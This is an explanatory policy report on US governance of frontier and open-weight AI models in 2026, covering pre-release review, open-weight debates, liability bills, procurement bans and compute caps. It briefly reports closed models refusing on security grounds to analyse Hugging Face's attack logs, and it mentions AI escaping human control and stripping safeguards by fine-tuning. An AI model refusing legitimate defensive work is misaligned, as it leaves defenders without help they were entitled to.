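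Some American companies have made voluntary commitments. On 3 December, US officials met six signatories of a White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

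Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only state laws less strict than it is. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and the president, a Republican, would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

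### Review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, must develop classified tests of cyber abilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

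In August, three unnamed people told Politico that the review wouldn't apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. Outsiders couldn't check either account because the White House finalised the framework in August but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

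At least one open-weight developer wanted a narrower exemption than one for all open-weight models. At a meeting in June, a representative of the American company Reflection AI argued that exemptions should depend on a model's capabilities, according to coverage that Lambert quotes. That would have exempted only weak models from review.

Officials lose little information because of the exemption as long as open-weight models trail closed ones, since they will already have seen the same abilities in a closed model. But they also lose the chance to test a particular model's safeguards before its developer publishes the weights, which can't be undone.

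The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review and could extend it by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline. A substantial modification would require a new review.

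An American agency can't force a Chinese company to submit a model for review before publishing it in China. If the NSA held back an American model, people could download an equivalent one from abroad once one existed, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The review would still improve the safeguards on models that millions of people use through American services, and show the government which abilities to prepare for.

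Who gets that warning depends on how the review works. Suppose an American company finishes a model, and without any review it would release the model at once and a foreign open-weight model would match it four months later. Now add a 60-day review, during which only the NSA has access. The foreign developer may be working independently, or it may need the released model's outputs for distillation:

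| | Rival works independently | Rival needs the released model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight equivalent appears | After 4 months | After 6 months |
| Time the NSA has to prepare | 4 months | 6 months |
| Time for defenders who get the model at release | 2 months | 4 months |

If the rival works independently, the review leaves the other defenders with half the time. The loss could be greater for general ability, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best public closed model on one index after only 64 days. The June order could have a similar effect, because it lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials could avoid the problem by letting software makers and security teams use the model during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before any wider release.

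### Using the delay

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model first showing a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. She thinks governments should use this time to make society harder to attack, because trying to deny everyone the ability indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling which AI systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

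A delay helps only if someone uses the time to patch computers. An unpatched computer is just as vulnerable to a downloaded model even if American companies have extended their lead by several months.

AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills, four to seven months, shows what is possible. Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find a flaw in a common program, and the program's maker has a fix ready after three months. Half of the remaining unprotected office computers then install the fix each month. The same flaw affects old industrial equipment, whose owners repair or replace only 5% of the remaining machines each month. These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the last few months:

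| Still vulnerable when attackers get an equivalent model | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 50% | 6% |
| Old industrial equipment | 95% | 81% |

Three more months reduce the number of office computers at risk by a factor of eight. They make little difference for the industrial equipment, whose owners need other protection, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

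Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI used an open-weight model to turn a Firefox fix into a cheap exploit, and attackers can do the same to target anyone who hasn't yet installed the update. Automatic updates might therefore protect more people than another month of restricted access would.

In four to seven months, defenders can search important programs for flaws, fix many of them and warn the people who run hospitals and power grids. Replacing old equipment throughout an industry or training a new generation of security staff would take much longer. Toner suggests measures that could start at once, including planning how to recover from a major attack and running a large programme to teach infrastructure companies about the attacks they will soon face. She says she isn't a cybersecurity expert and offers these only as illustrations.

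Governments can give defenders more time to prepare before a capability becomes widespread. Limited restrictions, such as keeping a new model private for a while, delay the date when everyone has the capability, and better forecasts let defenders start sooner. Reporting rules and pre-release tests help with forecasting, so they keep much of their value even when they don't prevent anyone from copying a model.

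Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, since a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Harms that take longer to prepare for

Biological weapons are the most serious challenge to this approach. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons able to cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take several years at best, and compares the effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

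Governments can put some biological defences in place faster than they can develop a vaccine. Toner lists screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving outbreak detection and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government could tighten an existing screening rule or buy masks within seven months, but it probably couldn't develop the vaccine in that time. Screening would make an attack harder, but it wouldn't help people who were already infected.

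A two-month review therefore gives much less protection against an engineered virus than against a software flaw. To prevent the harm, officials would have to keep the capability out of every widely available model until the defences were ready, and they can't do that by regulating American developers alone. Amodei similarly says that testing "would need to be global" to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because they threaten it too.

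Governments can also start building defences before any model has the full ability. Toner thought some models were already a clear enough warning that novices might soon get real help in making known pathogens. If a vaccine programme takes three years and open-weight models are six months behind closed ones, the programme has to start about two and a half years before a closed model can do the dangerous work. Nobody can forecast capabilities that precisely, so a cautious government would have to pay for some defences it might never need.

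### Limits on publishing weights

On 24 July 2026, American companies published an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But its signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their own data, and that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction.

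Events that summer partly supported the signatories. The export order against Fable and Mythos left Anthropic's customers without those models for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to open models after the July attack on its systems because commercial closed models had refused, for security reasons, to analyse the logs. A developer could prevent such refusals by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but they would still depend on the developer's permission.

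Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never advocated banning open-weight models. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals or hostile governments from using them. He agrees with much of the letter but doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation.

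Neither side wants to ban open-weight models as a category, but they disagree about whether a developer should have to prove that a very capable model is safe before publishing it. Two weeks before Amodei's statement, Lambert wrote that Anthropic's demands on distillation would in practice ban nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Even a ban that exempted existing models would hurt the American companies that build products on them, because those products need regular improvements.

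The companies involved all have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that OpenAI signed the letter after accusing DeepSeek of breaking OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. It also says Anthropic's preferred measures favour companies that already own the computing power. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

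Lambert and Amodei both point out that a criminal can still download a foreign model, which is the main weakness of using a national limit on publication to prevent misuse. The limit would matter more if American developers published the most capable open-weight models. In late 2026 those models came from Chinese developers, so a ban on American releases would mostly have removed alternatives to Chinese models.

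Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes more American open-weight releases. The leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Under the proposal, they would get this protection in exchange for releasing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had judged the risks. Defenders would then know roughly when to expect each release. The evaluators could compare each model with the best one already available for download. A release that gave criminals nothing new would add little risk, but one well ahead of every other open-weight model would take away time that defenders might need to prepare.

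### Rules on use and liability

Someone who breaks into a hospital's network commits the same crime whether the exploit came from Claude, a distilled copy or a downloaded model. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). But as models spread, the police have more potential offenders to find, many of them abroad. Prosecution also comes after the harm, so it's a poor safeguard against an attack that could kill thousands of people.

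Civil liability can reach companies that are careless but not criminal. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. If an American company ran an agent based on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the agent broke into a supplier's system, the supplier might struggle to collect damages from Moonshot, but it could sue the American company. The risk of being sued would give the company a reason to limit what its agent can do, whichever model it uses. Liability also suits systems that combine several models, because a court can start with the product that did the damage.

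Other proposals fit closed models better than open ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to introduce, would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their AI systems. If this requirement covered downloaded copies of a model, it would in effect forbid developers from publishing weights. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls. That could cover a program sold for that purpose, but people can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards with ordinary fine-tuning software.

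### Government purchasing and disclosure

A government can decide what its own agencies buy, wherever the developer is. An order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems became public in October. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Representative Nick LaLota that month, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

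On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report's 12 recommendations include banning the models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and preventing recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them.

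The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* says the programme would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access could mean distillation with the owner's permission, a method the government objects to when Chinese companies use it without permission.

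Companies might resist a ban on Chinese models because of price. According to Uren (2026) in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, API access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as access to Chinese ones. Uren supports an American open-weight programme but finds the committees vague about the specific dangers of using Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files, precautions that also make sense for American models.

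The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Hindustan Times reports that three people told Reuters about the plan, but that it wasn't clear whether it had much support. Airbnb, one of the companies it would affect, said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs a few Chinese ones through American providers.

Disclosure would fill a gap in the evidence about how widely open-weight models are used. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, but that count misses companies that run the models themselves. A disclosure rule would need to specify how far back to trace a model's origins. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so the rule would clearly cover Composer 2. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra partly on answers from DeepSeek's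 models, but calling Nemotron a Chinese model would make little sense.

These rules can reduce dependence on a foreign supplier and protect government data. They do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals don't bid for federal contracts or disclose which models they use.

### Public investment in defence

Spending on defence helps against every copy of a capability, whether the attacker used a distilled model or a stolen one. According to Rubin and colleagues, the June order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and to give state and local authorities more access to AI tools for defence.

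The proposed sums are modest. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal year 2027, about 3% more than the year before. At least $5 million would go to work such as using AI to test civilian agencies' defences. The more than $60 million for filling critical posts may matter more, because AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and a small water company may have nobody to install a fix.

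Early access for defenders would make this spending more effective. Without public help, the companies that can afford the newest closed models will fix their own systems first, while hospitals and local governments may still be vulnerable when an open-weight equivalent appears.

### An international cap on training

Most of the rules above would let developers keep producing new capabilities for others to copy. A cap on training compute would slow that production, and nobody can distil a model or publish its weights until it has been trained. But a cap wouldn't remove the models people already have or stop people from improving them.

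One country can't do this alone. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development in the United States until Congress had created a federal safety agency. Chinese developers were only months behind on most measures. They might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but they could keep going. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could limit open models, and he says the world isn't close to one.

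By early August, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't propose a particular limit on compute.

Countries that agreed on a cap would have to keep lowering it. If developers get 2.5 times as much from each operation every year, as Moonshot claims it did between Kimi K2 and K3, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two and a half years will achieve what 10²⁶ achieves now:

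ln(10) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.5 years

To hold capabilities at the level that 10²⁶ FLOP buys today, the cap would have to fall to 10²⁵ after two and a half years and 10²⁴ after five. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller clusters. With chips running at 25% of peak speed for 100 days, the three runs need these numbers of H100s:

| Time from now | Cap in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
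|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | about 47,000 |
| 2.5 years | 10²⁵ | about 4,700 |
| 5 years | 10²⁴ | about 470 |

Inspectors could probably find most clusters of 47,000 chips, but finding every cluster of 470 would require far more intrusive checks, like those in the uranium comparison. A cap is therefore more practical for slowing the frontier for a few years than for permanently limiting what anyone can build. Toner thinks controls built into chips might help verify an agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced systems, though these controls need much more technical work. She is pessimistic about using them to stop terrorists, who would need only a few chips to run a model that someone else had trained.
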